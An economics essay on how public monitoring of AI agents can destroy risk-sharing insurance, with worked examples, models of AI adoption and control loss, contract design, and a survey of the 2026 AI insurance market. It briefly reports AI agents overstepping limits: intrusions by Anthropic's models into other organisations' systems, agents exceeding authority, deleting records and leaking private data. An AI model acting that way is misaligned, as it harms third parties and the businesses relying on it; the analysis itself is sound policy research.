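An extremely risk-averse firm cares only about its worst possible outcome. Insurance would have guaranteed it 68, so it wants the report only if even the victim will have at least 68, which requires undoing at least half the loss. A firm that cares only about its average outcome wants the report if it saves anything.

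The threshold also depends on the size of the loss. With logarithmic utility, it is always a quarter of the ratio of the loss to the firm's wealth. Here the loss is 64 per cent of wealth, so the threshold is 16 per cent. If the error cost only 5 per cent of wealth, the report would help as long as it allowed the victim to undo more than 1.25 per cent of the loss. Late reports therefore raise a serious insurance problem only when losses are large compared with the wealth of the people who bear them.

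If a loss becomes harder to undo with time, a monitor's speed can matter as much as its accuracy. Suppose a victim could undo the whole loss immediately after the error, but the share it can undo halves every week. With logarithmic utility, a perfect report helps if it arrives within about 2.6 weeks and does harm if it arrives later. With a γ of 3, it must arrive within about 1.8 weeks to help.

Harms from AI agents differ greatly in how far they can be undone. A firm may be able to recall a mistaken payment for a few days, and restore deleted records for as long as it keeps a backup. If an agent has sent customers' private data to strangers, finding out whose data was sent does not get it back, although those customers may still be able to change their passwords or watch their bank accounts. Reports can also come very late. Anthropic found one of the four intrusions its models had made into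 other organisations' systems about seven months after it happened.

A late report may let the developer repair the agent before it harms anyone else, an important benefit that the example leaves out. The example also assumes that only one of the two firms loses. If a locked-in harm hits both firms, or everyone at once, they could not have insured each other against it, so a late report destroys no insurance between them.

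### Losses that money cannot replace

So far the loss has been a sum of money, which insurance can replace in full. Some of the worst irreversible harms instead involve the loss of what Cook and Graham (1977), in *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, call irreplaceable commodities, such as good health, family photographs or the life of a child. The market offers no equivalent for these, or only one that the owner would not think worth buying as a replacement.

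They measure the value of such a thing in two ways. The ransom is the most its owner would pay to avoid losing it, and the compensation is the least that would make up for losing it. The two are equal for something replaceable. For most irreplaceable things, people will pay a larger ransom as they become richer, and the compensation is larger than the ransom.

Suppose each of the two firms has a single owner with wealth of 100. The agent's error will publish one owner's medical records, which costs that owner no money but lowers their utility by 4. The owner is as badly off as if they had lost 64, because either harm reduces utility from 10 to 6. An owner would pay up to 64 to prevent the error but would need 96 afterwards to be as well off as before, because √196 − 4 = 10.

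Yet the owners would not insure each other, even at fair odds. Each has 100 whoever the victim is, and the loss does not change how much another dollar is worth to either. Moving money from one to the other would therefore lower their expected utility. Since there is no insurance for a perfect public monitor to prevent, it leaves expected utility at 8, and the Hirshleifer effect disappears.

Cook and Graham show that a person who can insure at fair prices buys cover until an extra dollar is worth as much to them after the loss as it would be without the loss. The loss still leaves them worse off if they value the thing they lost more as they become richer. If the loss does not change how much they value an extra dollar at a given level of wealth, they insure only the financial part. A household would then insure a member's life for that person's net contribution to its income plus the cost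 of a funeral, and would not insure a dependent child at all.

Many harms combine a financial loss with one that money cannot replace. If the victim of the error loses 36 in money and 2 units of utility that money cannot replace, the harm is again as bad as losing 64 in money. The owners would share the 36, and each would have an expected utility of √82 − 1, or 8.055, equivalent to a sure 64.89 with no other loss. A perfect monitor would lower that figure to 64, so it would cost each owner 0.89, less than a quarter of what it costs when the whole loss is financial.

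An exception arises when the loss makes money less useful, because people may then want more money if they escape the loss and less if they suffer it. Suppose the victim's utility is 0.6√w, which is again 6 when wealth is 100. The owners would then agree in advance that the victim pays the other about 47, which would raise each one's expected utility from 8 to 8.246. A perfect monitor would prevent this bet too, and cost each of them the equivalent of 4 in wealth, as in the original example. Cook and Graham's example of such a bet is buying an annuity, which pays only while its owner is alive, instead of life insurance.

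Irreplaceability strengthens the case for monitoring in the more ordinary case, where the loss does not affect how useful money is, because preventing the harm is still worth a lot even though insurance is worth little. Cook and Graham conclude that the benefit of public protection should be valued somewhere between the ransom and the compensation, here between 64 and 96. If an owner could avoid the disclosure by withdrawing the agent, a perfect monitor would help at any cost below 64, compared with 57.85 when the loss is financial. A late report would help if it let the victim undo any of the harm.

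Cook and Graham say their definition covers the assets in Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974). The same loss can therefore be a strong reason to wait for better information before deployment, and it can also leave little insurance that later information could destroy.

### Irreversibility in models of AI adoption

Several recent models address how quickly society should adopt AI while people are still learning about its harms. Their results depend on whether adoption is reversible and on where the information comes from.

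*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be dangerous, in which case a disaster happens at an unknown time. Each sector already using it then has a fixed probability of being unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

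People learn by waiting, because the longer no disaster happens, the less likely it is that one is coming. A planner adopts the new technology in a sector once its extra output exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it. That expected loss is proportional to the probability of lock-in, so if sectors could always switch back, the planner would have no reason to delay a more productive technology.

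In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming is initially 20 per cent, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the new technology would be stuck with it, and the damage in a sector would be one to five times its gross output. The best plan takes about 40 years to adopt the technology everywhere if its quality improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent. Faster progress slows adoption because a more capable technology also does more damage. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that these parameters are very uncertain, so the direction of the effect is more useful than the number of years.

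Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information would arrive whatever the planner did. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this independent learning. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, questions this assumption for AI. Some harms appear only when many people use a system, so delaying its release may also delay the information. When METR reviewed the risk from Claude Opus 4.6, it relied partly on what weeks of public use had shown.

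Gans compares reversible and irreversible adoption over two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out after the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. We can illustrate the effect with the earlier developer's yearly profits and losses, ignoring discounting.

If nobody can learn whether the agent is safe, the developer should release it only if the chance of harm is below 25 per cent. If the developer can learn this by releasing the agent and can withdraw it afterwards, the limit rises to 40 per cent, because finding out is worth risking a loss in the first year.

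If the developer cannot withdraw the agent, the chance to learn should make an optimistic developer start with fewer customers and a pessimistic one start with more. A limited release reveals something about the agent without committing every customer to it. A developer that puts the chance of harm at 20 per cent would release the agent to all its customers if it could not learn, but should start with two-thirds of them if it can. One that puts the chance at 28 per cent would not release the agent at all without learning, but should start with about 43 per cent of its customers if it can learn.

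Gans also considers "lab learning", which requires no adoption. Lab learning changes how much to adopt at first only if adoption is irreversible. In that case, it gives optimists a reason to delay but does not change the choice pessimists would make. The case for waiting is therefore strongest for harms that researchers can find in a laboratory. For harms that depend on how people respond to a system, a small release may reveal more than a long delay.

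*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and can never scale it back down. Both scaling up and the passage of time produce information. The firm may know more than the regulator, and may care less about the harm or more about the gains than society does.

They study an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm can scale up in each period and changes as public information arrives. The regulator sets each cap at the level it would choose itself, given what it knows, and imposes no taxes below the cap. They prove that no other policy has a better worst case, whatever the firm knows and however far its interests differ from society's. If the firm scales up more slowly than the limit allows, it does so because it values being able to stop at a lower level if bad news arrives, and society benefits from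 that caution too. When the technology has finitely many possible levels, the speed limit is also the only policy that both has this guarantee and would never later give the regulator reason to replace it.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers another use of delay, which is to make the technology safer. The harm is a permanent loss of human control over AI. A laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers, making its models more capable and making them safer, but the regulator does not know how productive the safety research will be. In a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that has proposed limits on the pace of AI development, the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent at full speed. It falls to 8 per cent if the laboratory devotes a period to safety research before resuming development, even at the lowest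 productivity for which Gan's plan can meet both a limit on monthly risk and a 12-month limit on delay. Under this plan, customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' services.

None of these models includes insurance that information could destroy. Acemoglu and Lensman assume a single risk-neutral representative household. Gans's planner maximises the expected benefits of AI minus the damage. Gans describes spending to reduce harm as a form of insurance, but it lowers the total loss without sharing it. Koh and Sanguanmoo have one regulator acting for society and one firm, and Gan measures catastrophe risk and customer services without asking how customers share losses. This makes little difference to Gan's conclusions, because customers could not insure one another against a loss that hits all of them. It matters more in the other models when only some people suffer the harm. As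 Schlee warned, a model with one representative person cannot show what people lose when news stops them from sharing risks. These models can show that it is worth waiting for better information before deployment, but they do not capture the harm that a public report after deployment could do to uninsured victims.

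## Can the risk be shared before the monitor reports?

A public report can only take away insurance that people have not yet bought, so the news did no harm when Hirshleifer's farmers traded before hearing it. The two firms could also protect themselves by agreeing how to share their costs before they switch on the monitor.

Suppose again that each firm has 100 and can avoid the loss of 64 by withdrawing its agent at a cost of c, but now the firms sign a contract before the monitor reports. If c is below 64, the contract requires the firm that the monitor identifies to withdraw its agent and the other firm to pay half the cost. Each firm is then certain to have 100 − c/2, whichever one the monitor identifies.

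| Cost of withdrawing (c) | No monitor | Report comes first | Contract comes first | Gain from signing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80.00 | 89.72 | 90.00 | 0.28 |
| 40 | 68.00 | 78.73 | 80.00 | 1.27 |
| 50 | 68.00 | 72.86 | 75.00 | 2.14 |
| 60 | 68.00 | 66.62 | 70.00 | 3.38 |
| 64 | 68.00 | 64.00 | 68.00 | 4.00 |

When c is 60, a perfect monitor makes the firms worse off than having no monitor if it reports before they sign, but better off if they sign first. The gain from signing first is ¼(10 − √(100 − c))², which grows as withdrawal becomes more expensive.

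The order of signing and reporting is not always so important. When c is 40, a perfect monitor is worth almost 11 to each firm even if it reports before they sign, and signing first adds little. Order matters more than precision only when c is above 57.85, which is also when a monitor that reports first does harm.

A contract that the firms sign before deployment also protects them if the report comes late. If the victim can undo a share r of the loss and the firms split the rest, each has 68 + 32r. If the report comes too late to undo any of the loss, r is zero and each firm has 68, compared with a certainty equivalent of 64 without the contract.

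### Why more information can no longer hurt

A contract here specifies, for every result the monitor might give, who will withdraw and who will pay whom. Let P be a precise monitor and Q a noisier one, with Q = PM as before. Firms that use P can copy any contract they could have signed with Q. When P gives the result yₖ, they pick one of Q's results at random, using the probabilities in row k of M, and do whatever the Q contract requires after that result. In every state of the world, each firm then has the same probability of each outcome as it would with Q. The firms can therefore do at least as well with P, and they may do better by dropping the random draw.

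This applies Blackwell's proof by imitation to two firms that choose a plan together. The proof works because the report can no longer remove any of their options. A better monitor is not guaranteed to benefit both firms, since one might then bargain for a larger share, but there is always some contract under which neither loses.

The same holds for imperfect monitors. Suppose the monitor is right with probability q, c is between 32 and 64, and an outside insurer covers the remaining risk at fair odds. If everyone signs before the report, each firm is sure of

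68 + max(0, (64q − c)/2)

Suppose the firms sign an agreement to share the risk before the monitor reports. When c is 60, each firm has 68 until the monitor is accurate enough to justify withdrawing, and 70 with a perfect monitor. The figure never falls below 68, whereas it did when the report came first. When c is 40, each firm has 72 with a monitor that is 75 per cent accurate and 80 with a perfect one.

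The proof makes the strong assumption that the contract binds both firms after every result, including results that make one of them regret signing.

### Making the named firm withdraw

A contract that shares only the damage from the error can lead the named firm to ignore the warning. When c is 60, the firm loses 60 if it withdraws but only 32 if it carries on, because the other firm pays half the damage. It will therefore carry on, and both firms will end up with 68, as they would without a monitor. This happens whenever c is between 32 and 64.

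The firms can avoid this by splitting the cost of withdrawal in the same proportion as the damage. The named firm then loses 30 if it withdraws and 32 if it does not, so it withdraws voluntarily.

However, much of the cost of withdrawing an agent may be lost profit, which is hard to prove. If the named firm can document only v of its cost of 60, it recovers v/2 and will withdraw only if v is above 56. One alternative is to refuse cover for any error that a firm was warned about. The named firm would then have 36 if it carried on and at least 40 if it withdrew, so it would withdraw even if it could document none of the cost. But in that case it would bear the whole cost, and the firms would be back to a certainty equivalent of 66.62.

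Because the monitor can make mistakes, a rule like this should apply only when q, the monitor's accuracy, is above c/64, the level at which withdrawing becomes worthwhile.

### Holding the lucky firm to its promise

Once the monitor has named one firm, the other has 100 if it breaks the contract and 70 if it keeps it. Firms that share a loss without a monitor face the same temptation to break their contract, because the unharmed firm has to pay 32 after the error. A court that can enforce that payment can also enforce one after a report, provided the contract is still in force.

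If the firms do not trust a court, they can pay in advance. When c is 60, each could deposit 30 with a third party, which would pass the whole 60 to the firm that has to withdraw. Smaller deposits also help. If each firm deposits b and the lucky one forfeits its deposit to the other, the certainty equivalent is

CE = 35 + ½√((100 − b)(40 + b))

A deposit of 10 gives 68.54, which is better than having no monitor. The monitor no longer reduces welfare once the deposit b reaches about 6.7, less than a quarter of the full payment.

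Karaivanov's *Dynamic Risk Sharing with Prepayment* (2026) studies a similar arrangement, in which a platform insures a person whose income varies and can hold part of that income in escrow. Prepayment makes leaving the arrangement less attractive and can allow full insurance. But it does not help when the problem is that the person can hide their income.

Hidden information would be a problem for the two firms too. Suppose one has privately tested its agent and believes it will probably escape the error. Without insurance, its expected utility is 10p + 6(1 − p), where p is its chance of escaping. This is better than a sure 68 if p is above about 56 per cent, so the firm would refuse an equal split after only slightly favourable test results. The other firm, knowing this, might wonder why anyone would accept. Developers usually see their own test results first, so they would have to agree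 to any contract before testing starts, not just before the results are published.

### What it costs when premiums follow the news

A firm that is insured when the monitor reports may not keep that protection for long. If its policy lasts a year and the error comes after renewal, the insurer can raise the premium at renewal to reflect the report. Economists call this reclassification risk, the risk that new information about a policyholder will move it into a more expensive class.

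The best measurements come from health insurance. Handel, Hendel and Whinston (2015), in *Equilibria in Health Exchanges*, studied the records of a large US employer from 2004 to 2009. They used the insurance choices of 2,023 employees to estimate how much medical risk people faced and how much they disliked it. They then simulated a market in which people choose each year between a plan covering about 90 per cent of their medical costs and one covering about 60 per cent.

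If insurers must charge everyone the same price, adverse selection replaces reclassification risk. People who expect high costs prefer the generous plan, which raises its price and drives others away. In the simulation, everyone ended up in the 60 per cent plan. A person with typical risk aversion and a steady income would pay $619 a year to have the 90 per cent plan at its average cost instead.

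If insurers can sort people into four groups by health and charge each group a different price, more people buy generous cover. But a 25-year-old who does not yet know how their health will develop is much worse off in this market, and would pay $3,082 a year to return to a single price. That is five times the cost of adverse selection and about half of average annual medical spending.

Handel and colleagues also varied how finely insurers can sort people. When the two plans cover 90 and 80 per cent of costs, the annual loss for this person, compared with a single price and the original two plans, is:

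| Number of health groups that insurers can price separately | Annual loss |
|---|---|
| 4 | $3,265 |
| 10 | $5,585 |
| 20 | $8,920 |
| 50 | $11,895 |

This is close to what the two-firm example predicts. More people buy the generous plan as the groups become finer, but everyone is worse off ex ante. The larger figures deserve less trust. Handel and colleagues warn that their measure of risk aversion can produce implausible results when the possible losses are very large, and $11,895 is almost twice what the average person in the data spends on medical care.

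Saving reduces the loss. In a version of the model where people can save and borrow freely, sorting into four groups costs $1,540 a year and adverse selection costs $269. Managers, whose incomes rise steeply with age, even prefer the four groups by $886 a year if they cannot borrow, because healthy young people then pay less when they earn less. This preference disappears if insurers can also charge by age.

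These people cannot use the news to improve their health, so they resemble firms that can't withdraw their agents. But a chronic illness may raise someone's costs for decades, while a firm can replace a bad agent. We should therefore expect the loss from changing AI premiums to be smaller than these figures suggest, unless firms can't switch agents.

### Insuring against a higher premium

A person can insure against reclassification as well as against illness. Cochrane (1995), in *Time-Consistent Health Insurance*, proposed contracts with a severance payment. Someone whose premiums rise because they develop a long-term illness receives a lump sum equal to the present value of the increase. They can then afford the higher premium at any insurer, so they aren't tied to their original one.

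The same contract could cover AI agents. Suppose that each of the thousand firms plans to use its agent for five years, with an expected loss of $6,400 in the first year. An audit at the end of that year will show that one agent in ten has an expected loss of $19,000 a year and the rest $5,000. We ignore interest and insurers' costs, and assume that no firm can change its agent.

With yearly policies, a firm with a safe agent pays $26,400 over the five years and a firm with a risky one pays $82,400. An insurer that tried to avoid this gap by promising every firm a flat premium of $6,400 a year could lose the safe firms after the audit, because they could buy cover elsewhere for $5,000 a year. It would then be left with the risky firms, which cost it $19,000 a year each.

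The insurer gives each risky firm a severance payment of $56,000, which covers the extra $14,000 a year for four years. One firm in ten is risky, so this adds $5,600 to every firm's first premium. Every firm then pays $12,000 in the first year and $5,000 a year out of its own pocket afterwards, or $32,000 in all. No firm has a reason to leave after the audit, because no other insurer can reduce what it pays out of pocket below $5,000 a year.

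This works because the money is collected early. Handel and colleagues point out that Cochrane's contracts provide full insurance only if both customers and insurers can commit to the payments, perhaps by posting bonds. In practice, an insurer can sign a long contract, but its customers can usually stop paying.

In *The Role of Commitment in Dynamic Contracts*, Hendel and Lizzeri (2003) tested how an industry copes with this, using life insurance contracts that list every future premium. All the contracts required customers to prepay some of their premiums, as the theory predicts. Customers who prepaid more were less likely to let their policies lapse. Contracts with more prepayment also had a lower present value of premiums over the whole period, which fits with such contracts keeping more of the healthy customers. In the working-paper version (2000), they estimated that long-term policies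 with level premiums insure the risk of reclassification almost completely.

This is good evidence that private insurers can share a risk before the news arrives, even when customers are free to leave, but weaker evidence that they could do so for AI. A life insurer can predict deaths over twenty years from long experience, and the person it insures remains the same person. An AI insurer would have to set a premium now to cover agents that nobody has built yet, and it might want to limit its promise to one version of one agent. Prepayment is also harder for a firm with little cash, because in the example it nearly doubles the money the firm needs in the first year.

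A severance payment insures a firm against bad news and, unlike a guaranteed premium, still gives it a reason to replace a risky AI agent. Suppose a firm could replace its risky agent with a safe one for $30,000. If the insurer has promised a $5,000 premium whatever agent the firm uses, the firm has no reason to spend the money. If the insurer instead pays a lump sum of $56,000 that the firm keeps either way, the firm will replace the agent and have $26,000 left over. An insurer that knew about the replacement could offer just $30,000, which would reduce the first year's premium from $12,000 to $9,400.

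Customers who find it hard to switch can also be easier to insure. Handel and colleagues cite work by Crocker and Moran, who found that employers provide more health insurance in professions where employees stay longer. An AI developer could apply the same principle by building cover for its agent's errors into the agent's price. Businesses that had built their operations around the agent would be slow to leave after a good report, so the developer could keep charging them the same price as businesses with bad reports. This would share the risk but also make the businesses dependent on one supplier.

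### Agreements between countries

Countries that negotiate over pollution face a similar choice about timing. Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, argued that coalitions form more easily among countries in similar positions, and that countries are more alike before they learn how much each will suffer. Early negotiations are therefore more likely to succeed, and better scientific information may have negative value if it arrives before they negotiate.

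Kolstad and Ulph (2008) modeled countries that share the same uncertainty about how much damage pollution does. They compared what happens if countries never learn the answer, learn it before they decide whether to join a treaty, or learn it after joining but before they set their emissions. For most parameter values, total expected welfare was highest when countries never learned.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Each of ten countries can cut its pollution at a cost of 1, and each country that does so gives each of the ten, itself included, a benefit of g. Cutting alone is not worthwhile if g is below 1, but a group of n countries gains from cutting together if n × g is above 1. A country will stay in the group only if the others would stop cutting without it, so the treaty ends up with the smallest number of members for which cutting together is worthwhile.

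| What countries know when they join | Members | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| g is 0.6 | 2 | 10.00 |
| g is 0.15 | 7 | 3.50 |
| Either value is equally likely (average 0.375) | 3 | 8.25 |

Countries gain an average of 6.75 if they learn g before they join, and 8.25 if they never learn it. They gain less with the information because it shrinks the treaty when cuts are most valuable. When the benefits are large, a treaty with only two members is worth having, so the other countries leave the cuts to them.

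The countries in this example care only about averages, as in Kolstad and Ulph's model. No insurance is involved, and the news does harm by encouraging countries to rely on one another's efforts. Na and Shin's argument is closer to Hirshleifer's because the news in their model separates countries that had been alike.

Later work has weakened the conclusion. Fujita, in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, extended Na and Shin's model from three countries to any number and found that negotiating before or after learning made no significant difference. Finus and Pintassilgo, in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, studied a more general setting and concluded that ignorance helps only in exceptional cases. They also proposed a mechanism that could reduce the harm from learning or even turn it into a benefit. The case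 for negotiating early is therefore stronger than the case for staying ignorant. Countries that have signed a binding treaty can use good science to decide how to carry it out.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) relies on the same timing. It proposes that AI firms commit in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits they make from transformative AI. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe*, O'Keefe describes this as a contractual commitment, which a firm could not drop as easily as a stated intention.

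Suppose a developer thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of making a profit of $1 trillion. Promising to give away a fifth of that profit would cost it $2 billion on average, which it might accept in return for goodwill or less hostile regulation. If it knew that it would succeed, the same promise would cost $200 billion. If it knew that it would fail, it would readily sign, but its promise would be worth nothing. As with the two firms, once the winner is known, the party that could pay has no reason to agree.

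The clause is only partly like insurance. It would share a developer's gains with the public, but the losing developers would get nothing. It would help people who stand to lose from advanced AI only if some developer makes an enormous profit, so it would not cover a harm that leaves every developer without one.

Since 2020 the discussion has mostly been about whether developers would keep such a promise and who should control the money. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Mueller and Harack, 2021) added the clause to a model of firms racing to build transformative AI. Firms in the model rarely wanted to withdraw, even after learning how capable their rivals were. This is encouraging, because that is when one would expect the leader to want to withdraw. But the result assumes that firms weigh their interests as they do in the model, and no developer has yet had to hand over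 a windfall.

Who controls the windfall also affects the race. The discussion *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* considers a chief executive who decides how to spend the money. Winning would be more attractive to that executive, who might take more risks to get there first. One reply is that the original report proposed paying the money into a trust outside the developer's control.

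*England & Wales & Windfalls* examines whether the clause would hold up under English law. A developer that regretted signing might try to undermine the agreement without openly breaking it, for example by moving its profits to a company that had not signed. The essay recommends stating the agreement's purpose at the start, requiring the developer to act in good faith, and expressly prohibiting particular kinds of avoidance.

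It also warns about competition law, and advises developers and industry bodies not to champion the clause loudly or urge other developers to join. The legal risk could be greater if rival developers signed a contract like the one between the two firms. They would be agreeing in advance that one of them must take its product off the market when a monitor gives a certain result, and that the others will pay it to do so. A regulator might reasonably suspect a cartel, so the developers would probably need its approval before they signed and before the first result came in.

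## How much insurance against AI harms is there to lose?

The two firms had insurance to lose because they could cover the whole loss at a fair price. Few businesses that use AI can do that in 2026. Most rely on ordinary policies that do not mention AI, some insurers are adding clauses that exclude it, and a few companies sell policies written for AI.

### The market in 2026

Insurers call cover "silent" when a policy neither includes nor excludes a risk. A firm whose AI agent deletes a customer's records might claim on its cyber policy or its professional liability policy, but nobody can be sure either would pay. As of March 2026, more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance. Insurers had mostly not priced this risk.

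Insurers are now removing some of this cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the forms that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced an optional clause excluding injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. The clause defines generative AI broadly, as any trained model that can create content or responses, including code (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force by August. No admitted product, meaning one from an ordinary state-licensed insurer, replaced the lost cover. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO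 Says*).

Other companies are selling cover that names AI. These are some of the main products, most of them from the list in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*:

| Seller | What the policy covers | Limit or date |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Guarantees that AI developers give their customers about a model's performance | Since 2018 |
| Armilla | Liability for model errors and agent failures | Up to $25 million since January 2026 |
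| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Liability for agents, linked to an audit | $50 million |
| Coalition | The cost of responding to deepfakes | Since December 2025 |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | AI liability for small businesses | Since March 2026 |
| Cowbell | Losses and claims caused by small US businesses' agents | Since November 2026 |

Cowbell's policy is close to what the thousand firms in our first example would need. It covers businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). Bacudo's *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (2026) lists the policy's triggers, which include an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval or producing inaccurate output. The policy covers both the business's own losses and claims by others, but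 Cowbell sells it on a non-admitted basis, which can leave customers with less protection if the insurer fails. Cyber insurers are also adapting because AI agents raise new questions about what counts as a hack, according to Rooprai and Saini's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026).

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* gives the best overview of what insurers offer. It compares 55 types of AI threat with 26 products and exclusions, using public material up to May 2026. Of the 1,430 pairs, 969 were irrelevant or had too little evidence. Of the other 461, 243 had explicit cover, 127 had silent cover and 91 were excluded. The paper counts a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, so the policies themselves probably cover less.

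The cover is uneven. Nine products cover copyright infringement and eight cover hallucination, when a model makes something up, but none explicitly covers employees' unapproved use of AI. One exclusion, by the insurer W. R. Berkley, removes cover for 39 of the 55 threats from the policies it applies to. Cover also doesn't closely match the incidents that people report. Seven products cover model drift, the gradual decline of a model's accuracy, but a companion study of 3,054 incidents found none caused by it, though drift may be less likely to make the news. Only three products cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

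OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud also offer some businesses indemnities, promising to cover certain legal claims over a model's output, mainly about intellectual property. These are narrow because no provider wants unlimited liability for everything its customers do with a model. A public finding that one customer is likely to face a copyright claim would not cancel an indemnity already in its contract.

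The market could grow quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites a survey in which more than 90 per cent of business leaders wanted insurance designed for generative AI, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10 per cent more in premiums for it. It argues that large firms could buy cover worth billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers worked together on standards and data. Early news could also prevent firms from getting this future cover.

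### Which harms strike one business, and which strike many

Most of the threats that insurers explicitly cover affect one business at a time. For example, a firm's AI agent might invent a refund policy, or a fraudster might imitate a company's finance director. Insurers can spread such losses across their customers, so these threats are individual risks.

The clearest shared risk is the failure of a model that many businesses use. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, three providers account for more than 80 per cent of deployments. The paper advises insurers to exclude, for now, losses from an upstream provider's failure. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* found no public product that covers the combined losses such a failure would cause across many insurers' customers.

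The harms that insurers are most willing to cover are therefore those for which early news could do the most damage to insurance.

It is not always clear whether a risk can be spread by insurance or is common to everyone insured. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system that passes an entire defective production run, causing thousands of identical claims at once. The loss is very large but falls on one manufacturer, so an insurer could spread it across many manufacturers if they used different systems. If they all used the same system, it would be a common risk.

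Several proposals would increase the amount of cover for large losses:

- **Mutual pools.** Businesses with similar risks would insure one another and buy outside cover for the largest losses.
- **Catastrophe bonds.** Investors would lose their money if a specified event occurred, such as a provider withdrawing a model. Nobody has yet agreed on a trigger that closely matches insured losses.
- **Public backstops.** The government would pay part of the losses above some threshold, as it does for terrorism in the United States.

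*Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that private markets could cope with catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, though with difficulty. It suggests a mutual insurer for frontier AI developers, together with government support. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) proposes requiring a few major developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. This would encourage the creation of a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, and a developer could not meet the requirement by insuring only with a company it owns.

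A mutual of developers would be unusually exposed to the Hirshleifer effect. A catastrophe caused by one developer's model is a common harm to the public, but it is partly an individual risk for the developers because only one of them may have to pay for it. Tests that compare whole models may show which developer is likely to need the mutual's money. If public tests showed that one developer was much more dangerous before the mutual existed, the others would refuse to join it on equal terms.

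### A little cover can still be a lot to lose

Limited insurance leaves little for a monitor to destroy if few people are insured, but more if many people have a little cover each.

Suppose the two firms can insure only a share k of the 64 that one of them will lose. At fair odds, each pays 32k and the victim receives 64k. Without a monitor, the certainty equivalent is

CE = 34 + ½√((100 − 32k)(36 + 32k))

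A perfect public monitor that reports before they insure reduces this to 64, whatever k is.

| Share of the loss that firms can insure | Certainty equivalent, no monitor | Cost of a perfect monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.00 | 0 |
| 10% | 64.80 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 65.81 | 1.81 |
| 50% | 67.05 | 3.05 |
| 100% | 68.00 | 4.00 |

The first part of the cover is worth the most, because it reduces the largest differences in wealth. Firms that can insure only a quarter of their loss still lose 45 per cent as much from the monitor as fully insured firms do.

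Large firms may lose much less than this. Trout treats firms as typically risk-neutral, and argues that many large ones buy insurance for other reasons, such as help with preventing losses and handling claims. Small business owners are more vulnerable, since a single error by an AI agent could cost them much of what they own.

### Monitoring can create insurance

The strongest reply to the paradox is that AI insurance is scarce partly because insurers know too little. An insurer that cannot tell a safe agent from a dangerous one, or a careful customer from a careless one, may charge too much or refuse to sell. Better monitoring would then make more insurance available.

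Adverse selection arises from what customers know before they buy insurance. Suppose each firm has wealth of 100 and may lose 64. Half the firms have a safe agent, with a 5 per cent chance of causing the loss, and half have a risky one, with a 35 per cent chance. Each firm knows which agent it has, but insurers do not.

At a single price, full cover costs 12.8. A firm with a safe agent would pay no more than 3.96, so it stays out. Insurers are left with the risky firms and must charge 22.4. A public audit that identified the safe agents would let their owners buy full cover for 3.2, and the risky firms would pay 22.4 as before. Judged before any firm knows what kind of agent it will have, the audit raises the certainty equivalent from 86.57 to 86.93. (Insurers could also attract the safe firms without an audit by offering them a small amount of cover that risky firms would not want. The audit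 would then gain about 0.25 instead of 0.36.)

Now suppose the firms know no more than the insurers. Without an audit, they all buy full cover for 12.8 and keep 87.20 for certain. With the audit, half pay 3.2 and half pay 22.4, which lowers the certainty equivalent to 86.93. The same audit therefore helps when firms already know their own risk and does harm when they learn it from the audit.

Moral hazard concerns what customers do after they buy insurance. Suppose a firm can require a person to approve its agent's large payments. Doing so reduces the chance of losing 64 from 30 per cent to 10 per cent, but the time and trouble lower the firm's utility by 0.4 units. A fully insured firm has no reason to require approval unless the insurer can check whether it does.

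| What the insurer can see when it sells cover | Wealth without an error | Wealth after an error | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it sells full cover | 80.8 | 80.8 | 80.80 |
| Nothing, and it sells partial cover | 97.1 | 61.7 | 85.68 |
| Whether the firm requires approvals | 93.6 | 93.6 | 86.02 |
| Which firms will suffer an error | 100 | 36 | 84.64 |

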